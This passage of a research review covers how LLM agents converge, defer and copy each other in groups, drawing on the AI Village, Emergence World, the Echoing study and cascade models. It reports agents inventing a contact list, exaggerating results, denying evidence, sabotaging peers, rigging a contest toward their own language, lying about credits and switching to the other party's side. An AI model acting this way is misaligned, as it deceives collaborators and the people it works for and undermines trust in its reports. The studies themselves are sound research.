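Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried forcing variety by having a judge reject any method that wasn't novel enough. On the two problems where they tried this, the scores matched or beat ordinary runs. In a separate audit, where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So the agents had overlooked at least one good approach, but requiring novelty didn't guarantee that they would find one.

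### Why separate teams write similar proposals

Research proposals don't come with a score, so it is harder to tell whether a team has settled too early. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared many teams' final proposals with each other. Small groups of agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, discussed one of 20 machine-learning topics and wrote one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions per topic for each kind of team.

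They measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many really different proposals a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of proposals, divided by the number of proposals. If the eigenvalues of this table are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the score is

exp(−Σ λ × ln λ)

For two proposals with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two completely different proposals (s = 0) have a Vendi Score of 2, and two identical ones (s = 1) have a score of 1. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4. The score matched the majority judgment of five PhD students in 87% of comparisons between sets of proposals.

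The table shows each kind of team's score with all 20 topics pooled, and DeepSeek-V3's ratings of a sample of the proposals.

| Roles given to the agents | Variety | Overall quality (of 10) | Workability (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A senior leader with junior collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
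| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

Surprisingly, the experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals. On neuroscience, for instance, they kept combining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses in their titles. The "students", by contrast, proposed projects on hippocampal replay, attention, alternatives to a standard training algorithm and several other subjects.

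Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses variety. Their scores, pooled across topics, don't support this very well, since proposals from teams with a leader were more varied than those from teams with no distinct roles. Pooling is also a poor test, because the score rises when proposals on different topics differ more, whether or not teams on the same topic converge.

Scores calculated within each topic give better evidence about leaders. In new runs with the model's word choices made less or more random than usual, teams without a leader scored about 3.4, while teams with a leader scored about 2.8. Seniority itself did not lower scores, since among teams without a leader, senior researchers scored slightly higher than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89), which reverses the pooled ranking.

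All these figures compare the final proposals of teams that had no contact with each other. They show which kinds of team produce similar proposals to other teams of the same kind, but not whether discussion narrowed the range of ideas within a team. Within a discussion, that range grew over the rounds, even as the group settled on a general direction.

### Larger teams, blind starts and mixed models

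Increasing the number of agents from three to seven added only a little variety, raising the average score within a topic from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen, Tong and colleagues also divide the score by the number of agents and report that this "utilization" fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Dividing this way exaggerates the fall, because a team of seven still wrote only one proposal per discussion, and each score covers 50 proposals whatever the team size.

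One popular remedy is a blind first round, in which everyone writes down ideas before seeing anyone else's. Discussions that began this way were more varied at first, and the paper recommends the method, but the variety often didn't last. For teams with no distinct roles, the final proposals scored lower with a blind first round (2.67) than when every agent could see the whole discussion from the start (3.13). For the student teams, there was no detectable difference. With GPT-5.1, a blind first round scored higher than the standard discussion (2.53 against 1.66) but lower than full visibility (2.82).

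Mixing models worked better. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each played one member of a student team, the score rose from 2.76 to 3.40, and variety increased on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, student teams showed no gain, but experts from different fields showed a large one (2.20 to 2.94).

The evidence that some models narrow ideas more than others is less consistent. Chen, Tong and colleagues report that in teams of experts from different fields, GPT-5.1's proposals were 46% less varied than DeepSeek-V3's. That figure is based on a variety score of 3.09 for DeepSeek-V3, but elsewhere they give 2.20 for such teams, which would reduce the gap to about 25%. In student teams, they found no detectable difference between the two models.

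They suspect that alignment training pushes models towards similar ideas. That is plausible, but GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in much more than their alignment training, and the experiments include no base version of either. Mixing models can also help for reasons other than politeness, since models trained on different data tend to produce different ideas.

### The effect of the first proposal

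In the teams with a leader, the first speaker had a strong influence. Later contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.44 to the first student's opening in the student teams. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of discussions with a leader, and with phrases such as "I disagree" in fewer than 1%.

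The collaborators were partly just following instructions, because the leader had assigned each of them a subject. They also had much less room to propose anything else, because they wrote an average of 337 words per discussion, compared with 1,203 in the student teams.

A maze experiment gives a cleaner test because it changes only who goes first. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested 32 models on small mazes in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025). In the paired version, each agent gets a map with about half the squares hidden. The two maps together show the whole maze, and the agents must agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when solving the mazes alone.

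The score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that the pair covers. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair ends two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75. When OpenAI's o3 was paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 went first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did.

o3 normally opens by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini opens by explaining the symbols on the map and little else. In one exchange that GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly imitated its partner's style. It still suggested coordinates, but it no longer tried to establish the whole map, and looked only for the next step. The imitation also worked in the other direction, with GPT-4.1 mini adopting conventions that o3 had introduced.

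To test how much the opening matters, Davidson and colleagues let o3 send one message and then replaced o3 with another copy of the weak model. This substantially improved the score, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze and so couldn't have given away the route. The longer two weak models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3.

Here the agents copied a partner's way of working, and whether that helped depended on which partner they copied. They had to agree on how to read coordinates, because two agents will get lost if one reads (1,2) as row 1, column 2 and the other reads it as column 1, row 2. Which convention they choose doesn't much matter. But if an agent adopts its partner's habit of looking only one step ahead, the pair may fail to solve the maze.

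### Agents that push back

Some models challenge a partner's proposal. In the mazes, xAI's Grok-3-mini worked well with models from other companies, partly because it objected to incorrect moves. In one exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move and suggested going back. Grok-3-mini recognised that they were confused about the map, compared what each could see, and asked for agreement again, after which Gemini corrected itself.

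The odds of any disagreement were about 40% lower for pairs of identical models than for mixed pairs. Stronger models disagreed more about strategy and how to describe the maze than medium-strength models did, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make agents more compliant.

An agent can also make it easier for its partner to disagree by stating how confident it is. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) trained models to solve divided mazes by exchanging probabilities. In one example, the first agent wrongly favoured moving right, but wasn't confident. The second gave moving down a probability of 89%, and the first then raised its own probability for moving down to 99%. The example was hand-picked and the models were specially trained, but it shows that a bad first proposal needn't decide the outcome.

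Anthropic tested two situations that call for opposite kinds of judgement. In the first, an agent had to notice that one of its four sources was lying. Newer Claude models generally did better, and when the source lied most often, Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time, compared with about 62% for the Sonnet models. The second was a hidden-profile task for groups of four, where the right choice might depend on listening to one dissenter. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

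It warns that making agents more sceptical would help with the first problem but worsen the second. This resembles the trade-off between Resistance and Receptivity that Hussain and Nielbo found. Mythos 5's results on both tests suggest that a more capable model can partly avoid the trade-off by judging better when to trust others.

Agents that push back can end up sabotaging each other if only one plan can win. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, but told each to use a different programming language. With every model tested, the copies began by assuming that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs eventually ended in a truce. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers gave way to the winner.

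Choosing a plan by contest may not work better than deferring to whoever spoke first. In one of these contests, the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. The losing agents also gave up what their users had asked them to do, which may not have been good for those users.

### When to share and when to keep searching

When agents converge on a plan, they save effort if the plan is good, but they stop searching for a better one. A simple calculation shows how the best choice depends on what they can learn from an early success.

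Suppose nine agents are looking for a method that works. Each untested approach has a 30% chance of being sound, and an agent working on a sound approach has a 20% chance of making it work in the time available. A lone agent on an untested approach therefore succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. One approach has also produced an early result. If n agents work on this leading approach, which is sound with probability q, and each of the others tries a different one, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is

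1 − (1 − q × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)) × 0.94⁹⁻ⁿ

| Chance that the leading approach is sound | All nine work on it | Four work on it | One works on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no better than the others) | 26% | 40% | 43% |
| 50% | 43% | 48% | 45% |
| 90% | 78% | 66% | 50% |

The agents should stay spread out if the early result means little, all join in if it is close to proof that the approach is sound, and otherwise split up, with some joining and the rest continuing to look. With these numbers, sending all nine is best only when the approach is at least 72% likely to be sound.

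The calculation assumes that agents on the same approach succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model don't, so the ninth copy adds less than the formula implies, and the case for spreading agents across approaches is stronger. But agents that share code can build on each other's progress, which makes it more worthwhile to join an approach others are already working on.

Agents can share what they find without adopting the same plan. The nine Opus 4.6 agents with different starting points shared findings and code throughout and still explored varied ideas. In early tests, Wen and colleagues found that sharing worked best when each agent had a full copy of the findings to browse, because agents then came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for. In the follow-up on sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it,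 though each figure comes from a single run.

A program can also keep neglected approaches from being abandoned by automatically giving them more attention. Wen and colleagues object that such a program evaluates an approach only by its score, so it may drop a good idea because of one badly chosen setting. An agent can read the training records, find the fault and try again.

Some tasks give little reason to preserve variety. Chen, Tong and colleagues found much less variety in proposals on physics and policy than in those on AI research. They consider this appropriate where the facts leave few reasonable options. Forcing agents to differ in such cases might only encourage them to make things up.

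Settling early also does less harm if agents can change course later. On two of the ten problems in the follow-up study, the agents first favoured supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, but switched to preference optimisation once it scored better. A team writing a research proposal gets no such score, so it may have no reason to reconsider its first direction unless a member objects.

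## How agents from different developers behave in long-running groups

Most of the experiments so far lasted only a few messages. An agent that works in a group for weeks also has to rely on notes it wrote earlier. If it accepts a teammate's false claim and writes it down, it later reads the claim as part of its own memory. Two projects have run groups of agents long enough for such effects to build up, though with much looser controls than a test with scripted peers.

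### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project by AI Digest, puts models from several developers in one group and gives them a goal to pursue for weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers April to December 2025, when 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek took part. They worked on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and they all share a group chat.

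The Village started with four agents working two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day when Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. An agent decides what to add to its memory file after every 40 actions and shortens the file when it gets too long. Its next session starts from that file, the current goal and the recent chat. Kozobarich observes that this process tends to keep conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them.

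Suppose an agent writes in a file that a teammate has a contact list, "not yet confirmed", and each rewrite of the file has a 90% chance of keeping those three words. After ten rewrites, the chance that they are still there is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

### A list of 93 contacts

One early goal for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

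All four agents then searched for the list for four days. Several people in the chat told them repeatedly that it had never existed, but they kept looking. Opus eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk. (The event did take place, with 23 guests.)

Tekofsky says the agents lost more than eight hours and blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief to all of them. That is only part of the explanation, because the other agents had little reason to doubt o3 at the start. A teammate normally knows what is in its own files, and they had no evidence of their own against its claim. The agents' mistake was to keep searching for days after finding nothing.

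AI Digest points to memory as the explanation for the long search. The other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them down, so they began each session with the list already accepted as fact. A wish to please people doesn't explain the search well, since people were telling the agents to stop. But some visitors also used the chat to distract the agents, for instance by encouraging them to look at cat pictures, which gave the agents some reason to discount what visitors said.

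Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, concluded that its computer was faulty, and convinced other agents that theirs might be too. This false belief should have been easier to resist, because those agents could have tested their own computers, whereas they had no way to inspect a list that only o3 claimed to have.

### A plan that kept growing

On another occasion, the organisers gave the agents a tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world and encouraged them to brainstorm uses for it. Opus 4 proposed an artwork large enough to see from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 suggested a scavenger hunt, which was more feasible.

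The agents then spent five minutes adding to the hunt and calling each other's ideas "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived". They added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure, a story that would pass between continents and a schedule covering 24 time zones. o3 began a flowchart for the data and planned an analytics dashboard. The project failed because it had grown too large.

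Kozobarich notes that each step made sense given the one before it. A global hunt needs locations, the locations have to be recorded, and the records have to be stored somewhere. The agents converged on a direction because every reply accepted the plan so far and extended it. No agent gave up a correct answer or had to copy another's idea. The junior collaborators in research teams did something similar when they opened with "Building on".

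The praise may reflect the request to brainstorm, which invited agents to add ideas without criticising them, as well as agreeableness. A single agent asked to develop a plan over several messages might inflate it just as much, so the group may not be the cause. Gemini's first reply cut the plan down, which shows that the agents could object to an idea as impractical.

Agents may notice the problem and still fail to stop it. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution before making policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy. They continued to do this even after warning each other about getting stuck in process.

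### A confession, a denial and an apology

AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a later goal in which 12 agents built a role-playing game together while some of them secretly sabotaged it. Each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and those that rolled a 1 were saboteurs for the day. Saboteurs had to slip a recognisable reference to an egg into the game, and the group could vote out any agent it suspected.

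Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a progress update to the group chat that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed at once. Sonnet denied having revealed anything, and when Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message. Opus 4.5 had been right, but it apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

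This is the clearest case in the Village of an agent abandoning a correct belief. Opus 4.5 did so even though it had an ally with documentary evidence. When two peers opposed GPT-5.4 and several other models on moral dilemmas, having one ally was enough for those models to keep their positions.

How the Village handles memory may explain some of this. An agent's prompt includes only the recent chat, so Sonnet's message may no longer have been in the other agents' prompts by the time they looked. Similarly, a small Qwen model was far more likely to follow its scripted peers when its own first answer was hidden. Agents can search the Village's history, but Kozobarich finds that they make little use of their records.

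Sonnet may not have been lying, either. AI Digest's profile of the agent, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reports that Sonnet keeps trusting notes in its memory that turn out to be false. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes Sonnet referring to something it had "mentioned earlier" when Opus 4.5 had actually mentioned it. An agent that confuses its own messages with other agents' messages could sincerely deny having posted one.

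In the same game, the group believed an accusation on much weaker evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 became suspicious of GPT-5 and converted the irregular spacing in a script GPT-5 had written into the letters E and G. It presented the result, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, as a hidden egg. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur.

The agents could have checked this argument by counting. Of the 16,384 possible strings of 14 Es and Gs, only 1,596 don't contain "EGG". If both letters are equally likely, about 90% of random strings would therefore have seemed just as incriminating.

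In both cases the agents sided with a confident agent over the evidence, accepting a false accusation in one and a false denial in the other. A tendency to believe the best of teammates can't alone explain why they accepted the accusation. Kozobarich remarks that once several agents share an interpretation, their agreement begins to feel like evidence.

Groups have difficulty correcting a decision once they have made it. The agents voted out another member, Claude Code, after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

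### A contest in which copying helped

Tekofsky reports that when the agents competed to complete as many games as possible in a week, those that copied others completed more than they would have alone. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. When the organisers repeated the contest without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it tried.

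Agents that explore so little have a lot to gain from hearing what works for others. The messages were also better evidence than o3's claim about the contact list, because an agent that read about an easy game could try it within minutes and see whether its score rose. Agents would soon have dropped a bad tip.

Tekofsky points out that this copying rather spoiled the contest, which was meant to compare the agents' abilities. It may have helped individual agents while hiding which of them could find a good game on its own. It would also have left better games undiscovered if all the agents had moved to the first easy one.

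### One copy of each model

In the Village, Claude agents led on nearly every goal but exaggerated their results. o3 and GPT-5 neglected assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. For two weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook its own misclicks for a sign that it was trapped, and it published a plea for help.

Newer models often behaved differently from earlier ones by the same developer, so a trait seen in one model can't be assumed to hold for the developer's other models. GPT-5.2 hasn't shown o3's habit of inventing resources and abandoning goals, and Gemini 3 Pro carries on through setbacks without distress.

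Tekofsky cautions that the Village runs one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, so these observations can't establish whether a habit comes from the model or from what that copy happened to write down. Gemini had recorded many interface errors in its memory, which led it to expect more of them. A fresh copy might never have developed that expectation.

Tekofsky therefore calls the episodes existence proofs. They show that agents can chase an imaginary list for four days, but not how often they do. The group setting can also hide what an agent can do. When the organisers gave a single agent one of the Village's goals, it was typically about as effective as the whole group.

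### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence AI, a company that builds agent software, removed some of these uncertainties by running separate groups that differed only in the models they used. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five simulated towns with identical starting conditions, each with ten agents in the same ten roles. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents died if they failed to earn credits and recharge their energy. They could propose new laws at the town hall, and a proposal passed once 70% of the agents supported it.

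The table shows one representative 15-day run for each town. The crime counts cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from *Emergence World*, an earlier report by Emergence AI.

| Town | Share of votes in favour | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Between 55% and 85% | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | High, on few proposals | 0 | 183 |
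| GPT-5-mini | No votes | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | Near 55% | 3 | 352 |

Akkil and colleagues chose the range of 55% to 85% in advance, rather than measuring it, as a "healthy band" between gridlock and automatic approval. In a news report for Fortune, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, Angelo (2026) presents it as the level of agreement in the Gemini and Grok towns. Emergence AI's first report did place both towns, and the mixed one, within the band. The later paper keeps Gemini there but puts the mixed town near the lower edge and reports high approval for Grok's few proposals. Grok's agents all died within about four days, so their votes are weak evidence in any case.

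The differences between the towns are more striking given the agents' role descriptions. The conflict mediator, Anchor, had instructions to create disagreement, by physical confrontation if necessary, because "the city evolves through disagreement, not consensus". In the Grok town, another agent punched Anchor within hours and Anchor hit back. In the Claude town, Anchor proposed that all public research claims be testable, and the proposal passed.

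### What 98% approval can mean

Emergence AI says the Claude town's approval rate suggests a "rubber-stamp dynamic", in which agents approve almost everything put to them. That would fit the idea that Claude agents defer to one another, but the voting rules alone can produce a very high approval rate.

The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal passes as soon as six other agents vote for it. If three agents oppose every proposal, the recorded approval is 67% when they vote before it passes, but 100% when the six supporters vote first. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal, which is almost exactly the six needed. About three agents per proposal never voted, and nobody knows how they would have voted.

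The proposals may also have been good, at least by the standards all the agents shared. One of the first was a tax on inactive agents. The constitution every agent started with already called stagnation "a breach of the Social Contract", and the proposing agent's role description said that the economy should punish inaction. The rule about testable claims extended an article that required proof for any claim of progress. Ten copies of one model, reading the same constitution, could easily approve these ideas independently.

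The approval rate alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A 98% rate could come from agents that approve 98% of proposals whatever their quality, or from agents that approve 99% of good proposals and only half of bad ones, if about 2% of the proposals are bad. Only the second group would offer much protection against a harmful law.

The prompt told agents to weigh each proposal and "not simply vote 'for' everything", so if they were deferring, they were going against instructions. The town's survival doesn't show whether they were, since all ten Gemini agents also survived, with much more disagreement. A better test would be to include some clearly bad proposals, or to ask each agent for a private verdict before it learns what the others think, as Mansuri and colleagues did with hidden profiles.

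The Claude agents agreed when voting, but they sometimes lied to each other. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against payment records and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town where an agent asked for help by claiming to have no credits when it had some. This was the highest number in any town, though a lie told to five agents counts as five cases.

### The same models in mixed company

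Agents in the mixed town cast the most votes and agreed least. This might be because agents running on different models preferred different laws, whereas shared preferences may have helped the agents in the Claude town agree. But the mixed town was also more violent than the Claude town and lost seven of its members, so its agents had more to disagree about.

Agents from some models also broke the rules at different rates when they shared a town with other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, GPT-5-mini's hardly changed, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

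The Grok result fits that description, but it could happen without agents adopting anyone's norms. Much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation. If each punch provokes another with probability r, one unprovoked punch leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − r) punches in total, which is 2 if r is 50% and 10 if r is 90%. A group of ten agents that usually hit back can be far more violent than its members would be among peers who don't, even if each agent starts just as many fights.

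The evidence that Claude agents learned bad behaviour from others is weak. One Claude agent, Kade, committed all three offences, out of 4,122 actions. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade responded by threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice. This looks more like revenge on one neighbour than the adoption of a new norm.

The mixed town also had too few agents to conclude much about models. The paper's breakdown by agent lists 237 offences there, compared with 352 in the first report. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237, and the third committed three. Agents with the same model in the same town had offence rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, although Akkil and colleagues argue that the offences depend on the model and not the role.

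They also caution against using the results to rank the developers' models, because they mostly tested cheap versions, such as Flash, Fast and mini, and the flagship models might have behaved differently. The overall outcomes were consistent across several runs, but the detailed figures come from one run per town.

### Agents that take on their partner's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a more controlled study, measured how often agents abandon their own role and take on their partner's. It paired a customer agent with a seller agent in more than 2,500 conversations. The customer had to book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies on good terms, while the seller tried to maximise revenue. Each had goals and information that the other couldn't see.

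In one hotel conversation, the customer agent began writing like a member of the hotel's staff and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted without pointing out the mix-up. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this switch of roles "echoing". It differs from accepting a peer's answer because the agent loses track of whose interests it represents.

They tested 22 customer models or settings with three sellers, giving 66 configurations. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had taken on the other's role. It agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time on a sample of 150 conversations. These are the rates on the three sales tasks:

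| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the task |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the task |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the task |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the task |

The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by about 43 percentage points between tasks. OpenAI's models alone cover most of the range in the table, so an agent's developer is a poor predictor of how it will behave.

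The models' ranking also changes with the task, as it did for the open-weight models that faced scripted peers. In conversations between a doctor and a patient, most models never echoed, but the smaller Llama echoed 30% of the time, more than any other model. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest the doctor's clear authority helps the agents keep to their roles.

Echoing typically began around the eighth turn, and conversations with echoing were slightly longer than those without (9.6 turns against 8.7). Agents might gradually follow their instructions less closely as the partner's messages accumulate, but a longer conversation also gives them more chances to echo. Most experiments with scripted peers involve a single exchange, so they would miss this kind of failure.

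Customers echoed more often than sellers. If agents were just imitating what they had last read, both should have echoed about equally often. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that models get more practice in training at representing a business. The seller's role also resembles that of a helpful assistant, who asks what the other person needs and offers options. A customer agent that drifts into it may be returning to its usual role rather than copying its partner.

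Helpfulness training could plausibly produce something that looks like convergence in this way. But a patient agent could take on the doctor's helpful role just as easily, and that rarely happened. The comparison between customers and sellers also isn't quite fair, because the sellers used only three of the models and excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed most.

### Reasoning, prompts and stated roles

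Step-by-step reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, and the rate was nearly identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%). In Soffer and colleagues' tests, by contrast, reasoning halved the rate at which models gave up a correct answer.

The tasks may explain the difference. Working through an exam question gives a model evidence about the answer. But if an agent has forgotten that it is the customer, thinking harder about which hotel package to choose won't correct that mistake, and the agent may reason carefully on the hotel's behalf.

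Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried three versions of the prompt. The shortest gave the agent a role, the second described how to act in that role, and the longest added that the agent represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with all three. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

The most successful remedy was to have agents fill in a short form for every message, with separate fields for their role and the message itself. Echoing fell to about 9%. Unlike an instruction at the start of a long conversation, the form puts the agent's role back into the text each time it responds. We would expect the drop in echoing if agents partly continue whatever the recent text suggests.

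The result is less dramatic than a comparison with the maximum rate of 70% suggests. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested the form only with GPT and Claude models, because Gemini couldn't combine it with the tools that the agents needed. The test therefore left out the worst model, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were already close to or below 10% on most tasks. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns, without the form, made the conversations disorderly.

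Measuring whether the agents finished the task wouldn't have revealed any of this, because about 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal. A customer agent that negotiates on the hotel's behalf can still book a room, but the person paying for it might get a worse one.

### Separating the model from its surroundings

An agent's behaviour in a group could come from its model, from what it has stored in memory, from its prompt or from the company it keeps. The three studies control these to different degrees:

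| Study | Memory | Prompt | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Each agent has months of its own notes | Mostly shared | One group whose members change |
| Emergence World, single-model towns | Empty at first, then different in each town | Same ten roles | Nine copies of the same model |
| Emergence World, mixed town | Empty at first | A different role for each agent | All four models |
| Echoing | Only the current conversation | Same for every model | The same three sellers |

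Echoing gives the best evidence that models themselves differ, because the customer's model changed while the task, prompts and sellers stayed the same. But its models date from 2024 and 2025, and they talked in pairs for a few minutes. The single-model towns ran for longer, but changing the model changed all ten agents at once. A small difference in how models tend to behave could grow into a large difference between towns, as in the retaliation example, and the results don't show how large the initial difference was.

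None of these studies can trace a difference to a developer's training methods, because they compare finished models that also differ in size, data and many other ways. The Village is the weakest of the three sources for that purpose, but it is the only one in which agents built up memories over months, and those memories may affect behavior as much as the model does. One could test this by giving a fresh copy of Claude o3's accumulated notes, giving o3 an empty file, and seeing which one looks for the list.

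## How copying spreads through large groups of agents

The groups described so far had at most a few dozen agents. In a group of hundreds or thousands, an agent can't read everyone's reasoning and may see only what earlier agents chose. In 1992, economists published two models of how sensible people in that position can all make the same mistake. One was by Abhijit Banerjee, and the other was by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, each person does best by following earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests.

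### A cascade in numbers

Suppose a group of agents must choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent gets a private clue that points to the right option 70% of the time. The agents choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. If an agent finds the evidence evenly balanced, it follows its own clue.

The first agent follows its clue. The second does too, because a clue that contradicts the first agent's choice leaves the evidence balanced. Their choices therefore reveal their clues. If both chose A, the third agent starts with odds of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of A. A clue pointing to B only cuts the odds to 2.3 to 1, so the third agent chooses A whatever its clue is. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice. It faces the same odds as the third and also chooses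 A, as does every later agent.

The first two agents are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. The group therefore locks onto the wrong option with probability

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%

When agents see each other's choices, a group of a thousand is wrong as often as a group of ten, apart from the small chance that the group of ten hasn't yet settled on an answer. If the agents voted without seeing each other's choices, a group of 11 would be wrong 7.8% of the time and a group of 101 would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes.

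If undecided agents copied the previous agent instead of following their own clue, everyone would copy the first agent, and the group would be wrong 30% of the time. A slight readiness to follow others can therefore double the error rate, even among agents that otherwise reason perfectly.

Cascades among such agents are also easy to break. However many agents have chosen A, their choices provide only two clues' worth of evidence for it. An agent with a clue that is right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) should therefore choose B if its clue points to B. People in laboratory versions of this game often break cascades. But an agent that treats a hundred copied choices as a hundred independent clues would need overwhelming evidence to disagree.

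### The same songs in parallel worlds

Hashemi and colleagues tested whether language models start cascades of their own. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. In the original experiment, people could download songs by unknown bands, and some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song.

In the new version, each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. The agents exchanged no messages, and each acted only once.

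For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 worlds. One world of 1,440 agents showed no counts, which measured how much each song appealed to that model without influence. Eight worlds of 720 agents showed the counts beside titles in random order. Another eight showed the counts but listed the songs from most to least recommended. Every world began with all counts at zero, so if different songs won in different worlds, early luck was probably the reason.

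Experiments with scripted peers can test whether an agent follows a majority, but not whether agents would create that majority themselves. Here, later agents saw the choices that earlier agents had actually made.

The counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. Hashemi and colleagues measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a song's share of the recommendations in a world with counts, and q is its share in the world without them. If the shares are the same in both, D is 0. If songs that got 20% of the recommendations without counts got all of them with counts, D would be ln 5, or about 1.6. In the worlds with ordered lists, D averaged about 1.6 for the eight models that answered without reasoning first. It averaged about 0.5 for the five reasoning models, which is what D would be if songs that got 60% of the recommendations without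 counts got all of them with counts.

The hits also varied between worlds. For the models without reasoning, a song's share differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two worlds with ordered lists, which is more than the average share of 2.1% with 48 songs. Between two groups of the same size that saw no counts, the difference was 0.3 points.

### Early choices and later corrections

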